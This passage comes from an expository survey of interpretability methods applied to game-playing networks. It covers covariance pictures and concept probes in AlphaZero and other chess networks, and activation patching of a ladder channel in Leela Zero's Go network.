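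McGrath and colleagues also followed individual channels at e4 from layer to layer. One channel's picture stays the same through all the layers, while another's changes. The residual design allows both, since later blocks may or may not write over a channel. A channel's label is therefore reliable only in the layers where somebody has checked it. For example, "Channel 40 detects knights" could be right in layer 3 but wrong in layer 12.

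### Pieces that don't belong in the picture

Covariance has a serious weakness here because the positions of pieces in grandmaster games are correlated. For example, a white knight on f3 often appears with a castled king on g1, and both are common in the same openings.

Suppose an activation is 1 when a white knight stands on f3 and 0 otherwise. If the knight is there in 40 per cent of positions, the king is on g1 in 50 per cent, and both are in place in 30 per cent, then the activation's covariance is 0.40 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.24 with the knight and 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.10 with the king. The picture therefore shows a king on g1 at about two fifths of the knight's strength, although moving the king would not change the activation.

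In the earliest part of the network, we can identify some of the pieces that appear in a picture only because they tend to be around. If the picture for an activation at e4 shows a king on g1 after the first convolution, the colour must come from patterns in the games, because the activation can't yet depend on g1. After a few blocks, it can depend on every square, so the architecture no longer helps to separate pieces that the network responds to from those that merely tend to be around.

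The earlier positions in the input cause a similar problem, because a move usually changes only two squares. A picture made from the current pieces would look almost the same as one made from the pieces a move earlier, so covariance can hardly show whether the channel responds to the current position or the previous one.

Rare placements also look faint, because covariance depends on how often a piece is on a square. Suppose a white knight on h8 raises the same activation from its overall average of 0.5 to 2.5, but is there in only one position in a thousand. Its covariance is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, against 0.16 for the knight on f3, even though the change in activation is five times as large. A blank square may therefore mean that the piece has no effect there or that grandmasters seldom put it there.

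Covariance can completely miss an activation's response to a combination of pieces. For example, suppose an activation is high when exactly one of two pieces is present. If each piece is present in half of the positions, independently of the other, the activation's covariance with each piece's presence is zero. Such combinations can build up over successive layers, so I expect the method to work best near the input.

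Moving or removing one piece in a position and running the network again avoids most of these problems. The result applies to a single position instead of an average over 1.4 million, but it can't lead us to attribute a knight's effect to a king. The covariance pictures are a reasonable way to decide which pieces to try first.

### The later layers

McGrath and colleagues say that most of the factors in the later layers remain unexplained. According to the ChessBase article, many factors look surprisingly interpretable, but the article includes no count. The four in the paper are about half a per cent of the total. People tend to publish the boards they can interpret, so four clear examples tell us little about the typical factor.

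Part of the difficulty may come from where the network has to put its information. In the version the team studied, the policy head has two convolutions whose filters each cover one square, and it scores a move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves. If the best move is a bishop from c1 to g5, everything that makes it the best move has to be available at c1 by the last layer. A factor involved in that choice may therefore colour c1 and leave g5 blank. Someone looking for the target square, or for the pinned knight that makes the move attractive, would see the bishop's square coloured for no obvious reason.

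Some factors may also correspond to ideas that people have no name for. In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, Kramnik told Doggers he had the impression that AlphaZero finds meaning in certain patterns that make little sense to people, and that players may be missing something important. He was speaking about AlphaZero in general, though, and a factor that people can't interpret is weak evidence of an unnamed idea, because the method can produce such factors from ordinary features.

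The pictures depend on the number of factors. With only one factor for the toy table, the best fit mixes A and B into a single pattern that colours squares 1, 2 and 3 in different shades, and nobody could tell from the picture that it combines two separate patterns. With 256 factors, one for each channel, the method could reproduce a real layer perfectly but would simplify nothing. McGrath and colleagues chose 36, but if a layer had 60 independent patterns, the method would still have to represent them all in only 36 pictures.

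Even with the right number of factors, the answer may not be unique. Suppose a table has just two rows, (1, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4), one for each square. Factors A and B reproduce it exactly, with weights of 1 and 1 on the first square and 2 and 1 on the second, so both pictures colour both squares. But we could also use the two rows themselves as the factors, and then each picture would colour one square and leave the other blank. Both pairs fit perfectly, so we can't tell from the error which is closer to what the network computes. Large tables allow fewer alternatives, especially if some squares contain only one pattern, but they can still have more than one answer.

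So a factor deserves more trust if it reappears when somebody repeats the factorisation with 25 or 50 factors, or from a different starting guess. The factors for diagonal moves would be good candidates for this check because they already have a clear meaning. An unexplained factor in layer 17 would be worth checking before anyone tries to interpret it.

Later studies often use sparse features instead, as *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) does for Leela Chess Zero, but researchers still have to choose how many features the dictionary should have. For Maia-2, a chess network that imitates human players of different strengths, *Playing Dumb* (2026) compared dictionaries from one to 16 times the width of the layer output. The study also measured how well individual features matched 93 labelled chess concepts, because a small reconstruction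 error doesn't show that a dictionary has captured anything about chess. It chose the largest dictionary, with 16,384 features.

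## Which human chess concepts does the network hold, and when does it learn them?

Probing starts with a concept that already has a name, such as "White can capture the queen". The researcher writes the concept as a function of the position and tests how well a layer's activations predict it. Factors and covariance pictures, by contrast, produce patterns that someone then has to interpret. Researchers can also use probing to compare networks whose channels don't match, because the concept means the same thing in all of them.

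McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's chess network layer by layer at many stages of its training. Their study is still the main evidence on when AlphaZero itself learns human concepts.

### How a sparse linear probe works

Let z be the list of a layer's 16,384 activations for one position, and let c be the true value of the concept there. A linear probe predicts c with a weighted sum:

ĉ = w · z + b

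Here w has one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The network stays fixed. Only w and b change, to make this total as small as possible over many positions:

Σ (w · z + b − c)² + λ (Σ |wⱼ| + |b|)

The first part adds up the squared errors. The second adds a penalty for every weight in proportion to its size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight goes to exactly zero if it would reduce the errors by less than it adds to the penalty, so the finished probe is sparse, meaning it uses only some of the activations.

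The weighted sum is deliberately simple, because a big neural network trained on the activations could learn some chess of its own. It might work out from the piece positions that a bishop attacks the queen, and it would then succeed on any layer that still records where the pieces are. A weighted sum can't check whether a diagonal is clear, so if it predicts the attack accurately, AlphaZero's own layers have probably computed most of what it needs.

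For a yes-or-no concept, the probe uses an S-shaped function to convert the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as yes. The score is 2 × accuracy − 1, so a perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0 when the correct answer is yes for half the positions.

For a concept with a numerical value, the score is r-squared:

r² = 1 − Σ (c − ĉ)² / Σ (c − average c)²

Suppose four positions have true scores of 0, 1, 2 and 5 pawns, and the probe predicts 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 4. The squared errors add up to 1.5. Predicting the average, 2, every time would give a total of 14, so r² is 1 − 1.5/14, or about 0.89. A probe that does no better than the average has an r² of 0, and a worse one has a negative r².

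### The concepts and the controls

McGrath and colleagues took their positions from 100,000 human games. For the concepts, they used the total score from Stockfish 8's hand-written 2016 evaluation formula and the formula's individual terms, including material, mobility, king safety and threats. They also added 116 concepts of their own, many of them simple questions, such as whether a player has both bishops or can take the enemy queen.

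A high score is hard to interpret on its own, because the network receives the whole position as input. For example, a probe on the raw input can count material exactly by giving each of the player's own pawns a weight of 1, each knight 3 and so on, with minus signs for the opponent's pieces. A good score for material in layer 12 could therefore reflect only the input. By contrast, no weighted sum of piece positions can express in general whether a player is in check, because a rook on e1 attacks a king on e8 only if the squares between them are empty. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input, and the useful measure is how far a layer improves on that baseline.

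Random labels served as a second control. With thousands of activations to choose from, a probe can find a combination that happens to match random labels in its training positions. If it also predicted random labels well in new positions, something would be wrong with the method.

### What, when and where

Each probe gives one score for one concept at one layer and one stage of training. The team plotted each concept's scores as a surface, with training steps along one axis, layers along the other and the score as the height. They call this a what-when-where plot.

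Stockfish's total score is the broadest concept tested. At 64,000 training steps, its r-squared is above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards. An r-squared of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is half the score's standard deviation. If that standard deviation were two pawns, the probe would typically be off by about one pawn. That's too imprecise to choose between two decent moves, but it is close for a network trained without the formula or any human games.

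Many concepts become readable at about the same time, near 32,000 steps, which is about 3 per cent of the way through a million-step training run. The network's opening preferences narrow in the same period. The rest of training refines the network's play.

Mate threats, where a player could give checkmate on the next move, also become readable. To recognise one, the network has to combine the attacker's possible moves with the king's escape squares. It does some of this in a single pass through the layers, before any search.

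The scores for two Stockfish terms, threats and material imbalance, peak early and then fade. The imbalance term adjusts the piece count for combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops. The network may have forgotten some of this information, or it may have used it to compute a better estimate of the outcome and no longer keep it in a form that a sparse sum can recover. It may also have come to judge threats differently from Stockfish 8, which was a much weaker player. The plots don't distinguish between these explanations.

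Several concepts about pawns never become readable in any layer. The penalty on the probe's weights may be part of the reason, so AlphaZero may still represent them. Suppose a channel marked every isolated pawn, one with no pawns of its own side on the neighbouring files, with a 1 on its square. To detect whether a position contains any isolated pawns, the probe would need a weight on each of the 48 squares where a pawn can stand, and the penalty would apply to all 48. If the network had instead combined this information in one activation, the probe would need only one weight. A sparse probe is therefore better at detecting concepts that the network represents in a few activations.

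The same effect may explain why, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the AlphaZero plots show the bishop pair most clearly very late in training and in the middle to late layers. A player can see two bishops at a glance, but a probe on the raw input could count them only with weights spread over the board. The later high score may come from the network combining this spread-out information.

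A linear probe can also miss information that a network holds. In the 2024 conference paper *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated this with a small network that squeezes a chess position from 768 numbers into 32 and then rebuilds it. As training went on, the rebuilt position showed more and more reliably whether White had a queen. That information had to pass through the 32 numbers, yet a linear probe on them became less accurate. A probe made from a small neural network tracked the improvement much better.

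Researchers still disagree about which kind of probe to use, since a more powerful one may compute the concept on its own instead of reading it from the network. With any kind of probe, failing to find a pawn concept in AlphaZero is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe isn't expressive enough.

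### Twelve positions with a queen to capture

The errors of a good probe can be informative too. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 12 outlier positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score gave White a much higher score than Stockfish did. In all of them, Black's queen could be captured.

Stockfish's formula scores the pieces currently on the board. If White is about to take Black's queen, the formula still counts that queen, and the engine relies on its search to play out the capture before it applies the formula. AlphaZero's network has to predict the result of the game from the current position, so it predicts better if it takes the capture into account straight away.

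The probe was trained to match Stockfish's score, but it rated White higher than Stockfish did in exactly the positions where Stockfish's score is misleading. Most likely, the activations it relies on already reflect the loss of the queen. I find this more telling than another high r-squared, because nobody trained the probe to notice hanging queens and the errors all have the same cause. The evidence doesn't include a count of positions where a queen could be captured and the probe still matched Stockfish. If there were hundreds, the network would account for captures less consistently than the 12 examples suggest.

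### Which concepts explain the value

Probes predict a concept from the activations. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's value, its estimate of the result, from the concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

This time c is a list of concept values for one position, and tanh squeezes the weighted sum into the value's range of −1 to +1. In the simplest version, the concepts are differences in piece counts, such as White's knights minus Black's. Dividing a piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives its worth in pawns. If a pawn had a weight of 0.2 and a queen 1.8, the queen would be worth nine pawns. An extra pawn would move an equal position's value to tanh(0.2), or about 0.20, and an extra queen would move it to about 0.95.

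During training, the weights approach the piece values that chess players conventionally use, presumably because a player with more material tends to win.

When the team used Stockfish's evaluation terms instead, material predicted the value early in training, while king safety and mobility (how many squares the pieces can move to) gained importance later. This order makes sense because AlphaZero trains against itself, so its opponent is weak at first. An extra queen decides most games between weak players, whereas an exposed king matters only if the opponent knows how to attack it.

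The individual weights can be misleading because the concepts overlap. A player with an extra queen also has more available moves, so the regression can assign part of the queen's value to mobility. Adding or removing one concept can also change the weights of the others. The shift from material to king safety during training is more reliable than any single weight because the regression uses the same concepts at every stage.

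### What Kramnik saw in the games

Kramnik gave a blind assessment of games between versions of AlphaZero trained for 16,000 and 32,000 steps, 32,000 and 64,000 steps, and 64,000 and 128,000 steps.

In the earliest pairing, the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude idea of what pieces are worth and entered exchanges that lost material in complicated positions. The version at 32,000 steps understood piece values well and took advantage. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the main improvement was in king safety when the two sides had different kinds of pieces. The version at 128,000 steps was better at judging which attacks would work. Its opponent sometimes accepted a sacrifice and then could not defend its king.

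Kramnik's account is one expert's impression of one program's games, but it agrees well with the regression. Material comes before king safety in both, and the first big change he describes happens as the network reaches 32,000 steps, when many concepts become readable. Unlike the probes and the regression, his account concerns decisions that won or lost games. It doesn't show how the network makes those decisions, because the games also involve search, and better values help a search find good moves even if the policy hasn't changed.

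### Probing other chess networks

*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* repeated the concept probes on open networks from Leela Chess Zero's T30 series, which closely follow AlphaZero's design. It tested for eight chess concepts at 12 stages of training, with a set of random labels as a control.

The study reports "a striking similarity" between these plots and AlphaZero's. The Leela network first learns to represent clearly whether it is in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen is under threat. Pawn concepts are stronger in the earlier layers. They include doubled pawns, which are two pawns of the same colour on one file, so probes can detect at least some aspects of pawn structure. Leela's developers save their networks after varying numbers of games, so the training stages don't line up exactly with AlphaZero's. The study can therefore confirm the order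 in which concepts appear, but not the timing of 32,000 steps.

An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), probed two self-play agents for four concepts on smaller chess variants. No database of human games exists for those variants, so the positions came from the agents' own games. The probes therefore don't require positions from human games.

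In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Unlike AlphaZero, this network learned from Stockfish's evaluations. They probed four of its 18 layers for six strategic themes, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In the early layers, the best probes are right in up to 85 per cent of positions. By layer 15, accuracy is mostly between 50 and 65 per cent. The paper concludes that the network's representations become more "alien" as it gets closer to choosing a move.

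That looks like the opposite of AlphaZero, where Stockfish's total score is easiest to read in the second half of the network, but the two results may well be compatible. A total score is close to what a network needs to estimate the outcome, so it makes sense that it appears late. A theme such as "advance the pawns on the queen's side" may help the network reach a move and be of no use after that. Threats and imbalance also fade in AlphaZero. A network may have used a human concept in earlier layers even if the concept is lost in the last ones, and I don't think explaining that loss requires an alien form of thought.

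The size of the dataset also matters. Lomasov and colleagues drew on a set of 1,500 labelled positions, far fewer than the AlphaZero study had from its 100,000 games. They then tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns and so makes memorised openings useless. The most accurate of their three methods scored as follows:

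| Theme | Standard chess | Chess960, after training on standard chess |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advance of the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advance of the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The losses in the table range from about 4 to 11 percentage points, and the paper attributes them to memorised patterns in the network. The network plays much worse at Chess960, which supports that explanation. But the losses could also come from patterns the probe memorised. If knight outposts in the standard positions usually come with a castled king, the probe may rely on the king, and it would then fail in Chess960 even if the network recognised every outpost. Training a probe only on Chess960 gives poor results for some themes, but that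 is to be expected with only 40 positions for each theme.

In November 2026, *Playing Dumb* studied when a network uses a concept, rather than when it learns one. Maia-2's input includes the skill level of the player it should imitate, so the study could vary that level while keeping the network's parameters fixed. It compared linear probes across skill levels for 172 yes-or-no concepts, from control of particular squares to tactical patterns. In 93.6 per cent of the positions in its dataset of blunders, Maia-2's move prediction at low skill failed to deal with at least one concept that its prediction at high skill handled correctly. This links the concepts to real mistakes, although with 172 of them we would expect most blunders to involve at least one.

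### Readable does not mean used

All of these probes show only that a concept can be worked out from the network's activations, not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes this point about neural networks in general, and AlphaZero's residual connections give a specific reason to worry about it. They can carry a fact computed by an early block through many later layers, where a probe will find it even if no later block uses it.

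One way to test whether a program uses a concept is to set it a task that it can complete only by applying that concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) did this for an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex on a 9-by-9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two edges. The simplest pattern beginners learn is the bridge, where two of a player's stones have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of those cells, the player can connect the stones by taking the other.

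For each pattern, the team generated 2,500 boards and trained linear probes on every layer at 21 stages of training. As a stricter control than random labels, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the geometry, and subtracted the accuracy of a probe trained on the scrambled boards. Two patterns that occur along the edges were also easy to detect on scrambled boards, so high probe accuracy on those patterns was weak evidence that the agent had learned them.

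The behavioural tests used 100 boards for each pattern. In the test for the bridge, the opponent intrudes into one of the two cells, and the agent loses unless it replies in the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. It was less reliable with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and captured cells, which a player can make dead. In a quarter of these tests, it still wasted a move on such a cell. The probes for these concepts were also weaker.

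The most useful finding for chess is that the agent's behaviour began to improve before the probe results did, and that moves chosen with search passed the tests before moves taken from the policy alone. Search seems to discover a pattern by trying out moves, and the layers come to represent it as the policy learns to imitate the search. If AlphaZero learns chess the same way, the full program may act on a concept for a while before a what-when-where plot shows it in the network.

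Lovering and colleagues also found that the last layers best represent patterns that win at once when completed, while the middle layers best represent patterns that help only in the longer run. They see a similar division in the AlphaZero plots, with being in check represented in higher layers and material imbalance in lower ones.

Even so, the tests show only that representation and behaviour develop in parallel. The team didn't alter the activations to see whether the agent would then miss a bridge, and they acknowledge that in all of the tests for connecting patterns, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain. An agent with a general habit of blocking such chains would pass many of these tests without having learned the patterns themselves.

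Pálsson and Björnsson measured a concept's importance more directly, by preventing a network from learning it. They used the small evaluation network of Stockfish 15.1. Stockfish replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network from version 12 on, and their earlier study, *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, had found that the network evaluates king safety differently from the old formula. For each of six concepts, they trained a new network on data that excluded every position containing the concept, then had it play 9,000 games against a network trained on all the data.

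| Positions removed from training | Loss of strength (Elo) |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last concept was chosen to be useless, and removing it made no measurable difference. The network trained without examples of a bishop-pair advantage undervalued the second bishop, so the removal had the intended effect.

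Probe accuracy was highest for the queen and lowest for the dark-square pawns, matching the largest and smallest losses of Elo. But it was almost the same for the pair of bishops and the pair of knights, although losing the bishops reduced playing strength twice as much. Across the six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss of Elo was 0.69. With only six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

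Pálsson and Björnsson found a better measure by taking the probe's accuracy on the normal network and subtracting its accuracy on the network trained without positions that show the concept. This difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the loss of Elo when the probe was a small neural network. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network instead, a common control, hardly helped. The better measure requires training a new network for each concept, which is practical for Stockfish's small network but would take a great deal of computation for AlphaZero. It also assumes that removing the positions removes only the concept, but the network may also lose other knowledge it would have learned from them.

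So the height of a what-when-where plot shouldn't be used to rank AlphaZero's chess concepts by importance. If one concept scores 0.9 and another 0.7, the first is easier to read from the network with a sparse sum. The order in which concepts appear is less affected by this problem, because each concept is compared with itself at an earlier stage.

Changing the activations is a more practical test for a large network. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the same Stockfish 8 terms as McGrath's team, but instead of using probes, they measured which concepts a Leela transformer's policy favours. They computed how much each legal move would change a concept such as king safety, then averaged the changes, weighted by the policy's probabilities. If the policy gives 70 per cent to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30 per cent to one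 that worsens it by 20, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1.

They then looked for the direction in a layer's activations that most affects this preference, and pushed the activations along it. Reducing the influence of the opponent's threats at layer 13 raised the share of chess puzzles the network solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. Pushing in random directions helped much less. With the same change, the network also solved 71.7 per cent of a separate set of puzzles that some middle layer had solved but the final policy had got wrong.

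So a human concept can correspond to something that changes the moves of a network in AlphaZero's family. But the direction came from the policy's response, not from a probe, so the result doesn't show that the activations a probe would pick out are the ones that affect the moves. Stockfish's definition of a threat is also only a stand-in for whatever the network computes, so the push may have changed a broader tendency to choose safe moves.

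## What does a Go network represent, and how does it judge a ladder?

The most detailed study of a self-taught Go network examines Leela Zero, a near-exact copy of AlphaGo Zero. In 2023 Haoxing Du, then an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied its largest network, which has 40 residual blocks of 256 channels and 47 million parameters. She chose it over KataGo, a stronger program, because KataGo receives information about ladders as part of its input, so there is little to discover about how its network evaluates them. Du studied the network without the search.

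### Running the output stage early

Normally only the last layer feeds the policy head. Du took the activations after each earlier block and sent them through the same head, as if the remaining blocks didn't exist. This method is called the logit lens, and researchers first used it on language models. A logit is the raw score that the head gives a move, and the usual formula turns the scores into probabilities:

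probability of a move = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all moves

Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training. It reuses the weights that the network applies to its last layer, so it can't add any knowledge of Go that the network lacks.

Du numbers the blocks from 0 to 39. The picture from layer 0 looks nothing like the final policy, but the shape of the position is already recognisable in it. In the two positions she shows, the brightest points at layer 10 are already roughly the moves that the final policy ranks highest. The pictures stay noisy well past layer 10 and come close to the final policy only after layer 30.

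To measure the trend, she averaged the Kullback-Leibler divergence over 50 positions from real games:

D = Σ p log (p / q)

Here p is the final policy's probability for a move, q is the probability read from the earlier layer, and the sum runs over all moves. D is zero when the two policies agree. Suppose there are only two moves and the final policy gives them 80 and 20 per cent. An early layer that gives 50 and 50 has a divergence of 0.19, and a later one that gives 70 and 30 has a divergence of 0.03.

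The training loss has no term that requires the policy head to be able to read the middle layers' output. The method works because the residual connections tend to keep a number in the same channel and at the same board point. Most channels that Du examined keep their role for many layers, though some change it partway through. A block can erase a channel by adding a large negative number, because the network then replaces the negative total with zero. A noisy picture from layer 5 may therefore mean that the layer contains little about the next move, or that it stores the information in a form that the policy head can't read.

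### A channel for moves and an edge for passing

The policy head is simple enough to understand by reading its weights. At each point on the board, it first combines the 256 channels into two numbers. A table of weights then turns the resulting 722 numbers into 362 scores, one for each intersection and one for passing. For each intersection, the table does little more than add the two numbers at that point.

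Du worked backwards from the second sheet and found that channel 166 contributes most to it. In the last layer, this channel resembles the policy, with the highest activations on the best moves. Even in layer 0, it is active only on empty points, where a stone could legally go. Channels that count against a move tend to mark illegal ones.

The first sheet also shows the policy, but shifted down one row, so the information about each point is stored at the point below it. The head's weights move it back up. McGrath's team warned about this kind of displacement when they coloured chessboards by activation. In Leela Zero, the shift serves to free the top row of the sheet for the passing score, which has to be stored somewhere on the grid even though passing has no location on the board. The head computes that score mainly from the top row.

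Du also used the weights to predict that a position with its best moves on the third row from the bottom would make passing more likely than the same position rotated so that those moves lie along another side. This is because the second sheet contributes slightly to the score for passing, and that row contributes more than any other part of the sheet. The rules of Go are the same in all four orientations, so a player would have no reason to expect rotation to affect passing.

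Du built such a position and ran the network on all four versions. The probabilities for ordinary moves were essentially the same, but passing was two to three times as likely in the orientation she had predicted. The position is artificial, and passing is seldom close to the best move in a normal game, so the flaw would hardly ever make Leela Zero play worse. But the result is much better evidence about the picture than a resemblance, because Du predicted a previously unknown quirk of the program's behaviour from its weights, and her prediction could easily have been wrong.

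It is still unclear why the network uses an edge. The edges are emptier than most of the board, which makes them a sensible place to store facts about the whole board, but the corners are even emptier. Du often saw activity along the other three edges too, and suspects that some of it relates to the network's value estimate.

### Why some sheets look like a checkerboard

Many of Leela Zero's channels show a pattern of alternating bright and dark points that doesn't correspond to anything on the board. The pattern's purpose is clear from the weights of the value head.

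This head combines the 256 channels into a single sheet and computes 256 intermediate numbers from it. Six of them raise the value, 49 lower it, and the other 201 have almost no effect. The six that raise it add up the sheet's values at points in a checkerboard pattern, and the 49 that lower it use the same pattern offset by one column. So a high activation at one point can count in favour of the player to move, while the same activation at the next point counts against them.

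Someone who used this activation map to find weak groups would be misled, because the activation at a point depends partly on which checkerboard the point belongs to. Without the weights, it would be easy to dismiss the pattern as noise.

Networks that generate images are known to produce similar patterns, which earlier research traced to filters that skip pixels or to steps that shrink the image. Leela Zero has neither. Du concludes only that the network learned to use the pattern during training, and doesn't explain how it arises.

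### Copying a blocking stone from one board to another

A ladder breaker is a defender's stone in the path of a ladder. The attacker should continue the ladder when there is no breaker and play elsewhere when there is one.

Du generated 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair show the start of the same ladder with Black to attack, but only one has a breaker. On each board she recorded the natural logarithm of the policy's probability for the move that continues the ladder. The average was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7 and 3.4 per cent. The policy therefore distinguishes the two cases clearly in a single pass, without search.

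To find where the network makes the distinction, she used activation patching. It takes three runs of the network:

1. Run the board with the breaker and save the activations.
2. Run the board without the breaker and note the probability of the ladder move.
3. Run the board without the breaker again, but overwrite some of its activations with the saved ones, and let the later layers continue from there.

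If the probability stays the same in the third run, the overwritten activations didn't matter for this decision. If it falls to the level of the board with the breaker, they carry the entire difference. Du expresses the effect as a percentage:

effect = (patched − without breaker) / (with breaker − without breaker)

All three quantities are logarithms of the ladder move's probability. If a patch lowers the average from −0.925 to −2.15, a change of −1.225, the effect is −1.225 / −2.45, or 50 per cent.

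One channel stood out. Overwriting only channel 118, and only in layers 0 to 4, had an effect of 79.9 per cent. The next most important channel, number 244, had an effect of 15.7 per cent in the same layers. Applying these percentages to the averages gives the probabilities in the two middle rows:

| Board | Log probability | Probability of the ladder move |
|---|---|---|
| No breaker | −0.925 | 39.7% |
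| No breaker, channel 244 patched | −1.310 | 27.0% |
| No breaker, channel 118 patched | −2.883 | 5.6% |
| Breaker | −3.375 | 3.4% |

The patch to channel 118 covers about 94 per cent of the drop when measured in plain probability, but less when measured in logarithms. This is because the remaining fall, from 5.6 to 3.4 per cent, is small in probability but makes up a fifth of the drop in logarithms.

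The patch changes five sets of 361 activations, or 1,805 of the 3.7 million in the 40 layers. It gives stronger evidence than a probe could, because it shows that changing the channel affects the rest of the network.

### How early the judgement forms

Information spreads two points per block, so the breaker in Du's example board needs at least four layers to affect the ladder move. The activations of channel 118 on the two boards differ drastically by layer 4, so the breaker's influence reaches the ladder about as early as the design allows. If a breaker is more than eleven lines from the ladder, its influence can only arrive after layer 4.

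The computation before and after this channel is much harder to describe. When Du patched each channel separately, across all layers at once, only 13 of the 256 had an effect below 0.1 per cent, and another 91 had an effect between 0.1 and 1 per cent. She also used path patching, which changes what one layer passes directly to a chosen later stage and leaves its other connections unchanged. The layers before layer 10 have essentially no direct effect on the output. Most of the middle layers contribute a little and the late ones more, but some late layers have the opposite effect and make the policy less confident about the ladder move when no breaker is present.

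Du also tried to find out how channel 118 gets its information. She identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that matter, spread over 89 channels in layers 0 to 3. Together they reproduced an effect of only 31.5 per cent, about two fifths of the effect of patching channel 118. So the network computes the signal in many places, passes it through one channel, and spreads it out again.

### The channel does not detect ladders

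When Du moved one of the black stones so that the board no longer had a ladder, the policy changed completely, but channel 118 looked almost the same. This is evidence against calling the channel a ladder detector, although pictures of it on her original boards would support the name.

The channel must therefore respond to something simpler, probably a defender's stone on a certain diagonal, whether or not a ladder is about to run along it. Another part of the network has to detect the ladder and combine that with the channel's signal. Du's 50 pairs couldn't have shown this, because every board in them contained a ladder and activation patching only measures the effect of what differs between the two boards of a pair.

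Channel 118 also handles only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left, one of four possible directions. Convolutions don't treat a rotated pattern as the same pattern, so the network has to learn each direction separately. Participants in a Redwood training programme looked at the other three and found a similar early channel for each.

The boards were simple in other ways. Most would look bare to a Go player, the breaker was always a single stone, and the ladders had only two starting lengths because Leela Zero judged shorter and longer ones much less accurately. Du thinks the longer ones are difficult because strong players almost never play a ladder out, so long ladders rarely appear in the training games.

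### What a network needs to learn ladders

David Wu ran into a related difficulty before he wrote KataGo. *GoNN*, which he published under the name lightvector, describes experiments from 2017 and 2018 with networks trained to predict the moves of strong human players. When he trained a network only to mark the groups that a ladder could capture, three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders about ten points long, close to the farthest their convolutions could reach. So ladders are not too complicated for a small convolutional network.

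Networks trained to predict the next move still failed to learn ladders. Wu added a block that slants the board so that its diagonals become columns, then passes information along those columns. This helped a great deal when the network was trained directly on ladders, but it didn't teach the move predictor to read them. He suspects the training games were the cause. Good players mostly start a ladder when it works and run from one when it doesn't, so a network can predict their moves just from the presence of a ladder. The move predictor handled most ladders only once Wu supplied the answer as an input, and it still made occasional mistakes in positions that professionals would avoid.

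He suggested at the time that self-play might be different, naming Leela Zero as an example. Du's study is consistent with this. In self-play, a weak early network starts many ladders that fail, and the search then reveals how much the player loses by them.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025; a different Wu) compares two ten-block networks trained on a million human games. One has only residual blocks, and the other replaces three of these with transformer blocks, which let information cross the board in one step. The team froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict whether the defender escapes from a ladder. The prediction was right in 59.15 per cent of test positions for the residual network and 80.01 per cent for the mixed one.

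Half the escape attempts in the test set succeeded, but uncertain answers counted as wrong, so the first figure isn't quite comparable with the 50% expected from random guessing. Both networks learned from the same games, so the gain came from the better design. A network can evidently learn something about ladders from human games if information travels across the board easily enough.

Ju and colleagues also plotted attention maps, which show how strongly one point draws on each of the others in a transformer block. In one position, the map for the move that saves three black stones highlights those stones and a distant black stone that they can connect to. This suggests that the network may have found the path of the ladder, but the map is one of 4,332 for that position, since each of the three transformer blocks has four sets of attention values for each of the 361 points. Nobody tested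 whether changing the attention would change the move, so the map is much weaker evidence than Du's patch of how the network chooses its move.

### Words from ten thousand reviewed games

Ladders are easier to study because a program can check the answer. Much of what Go players talk about is vaguer. There is no formula, for instance, for *sente*, which roughly means holding the initiative, or for "good shape", which describes stones that work well together.

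*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used comments as a substitute. The researchers collected 10,000 games, nearly all on full-sized boards, that volunteers had reviewed for weaker players. The games came with about 458,000 comments. For each of 30 Go terms, they trained linear probes, like those used on AlphaZero's chess network, to predict from the activations whether the comment on a position contains the term. For cuts, eyes, ladders and walls, they also wrote rules that check whether the pattern is on the board.

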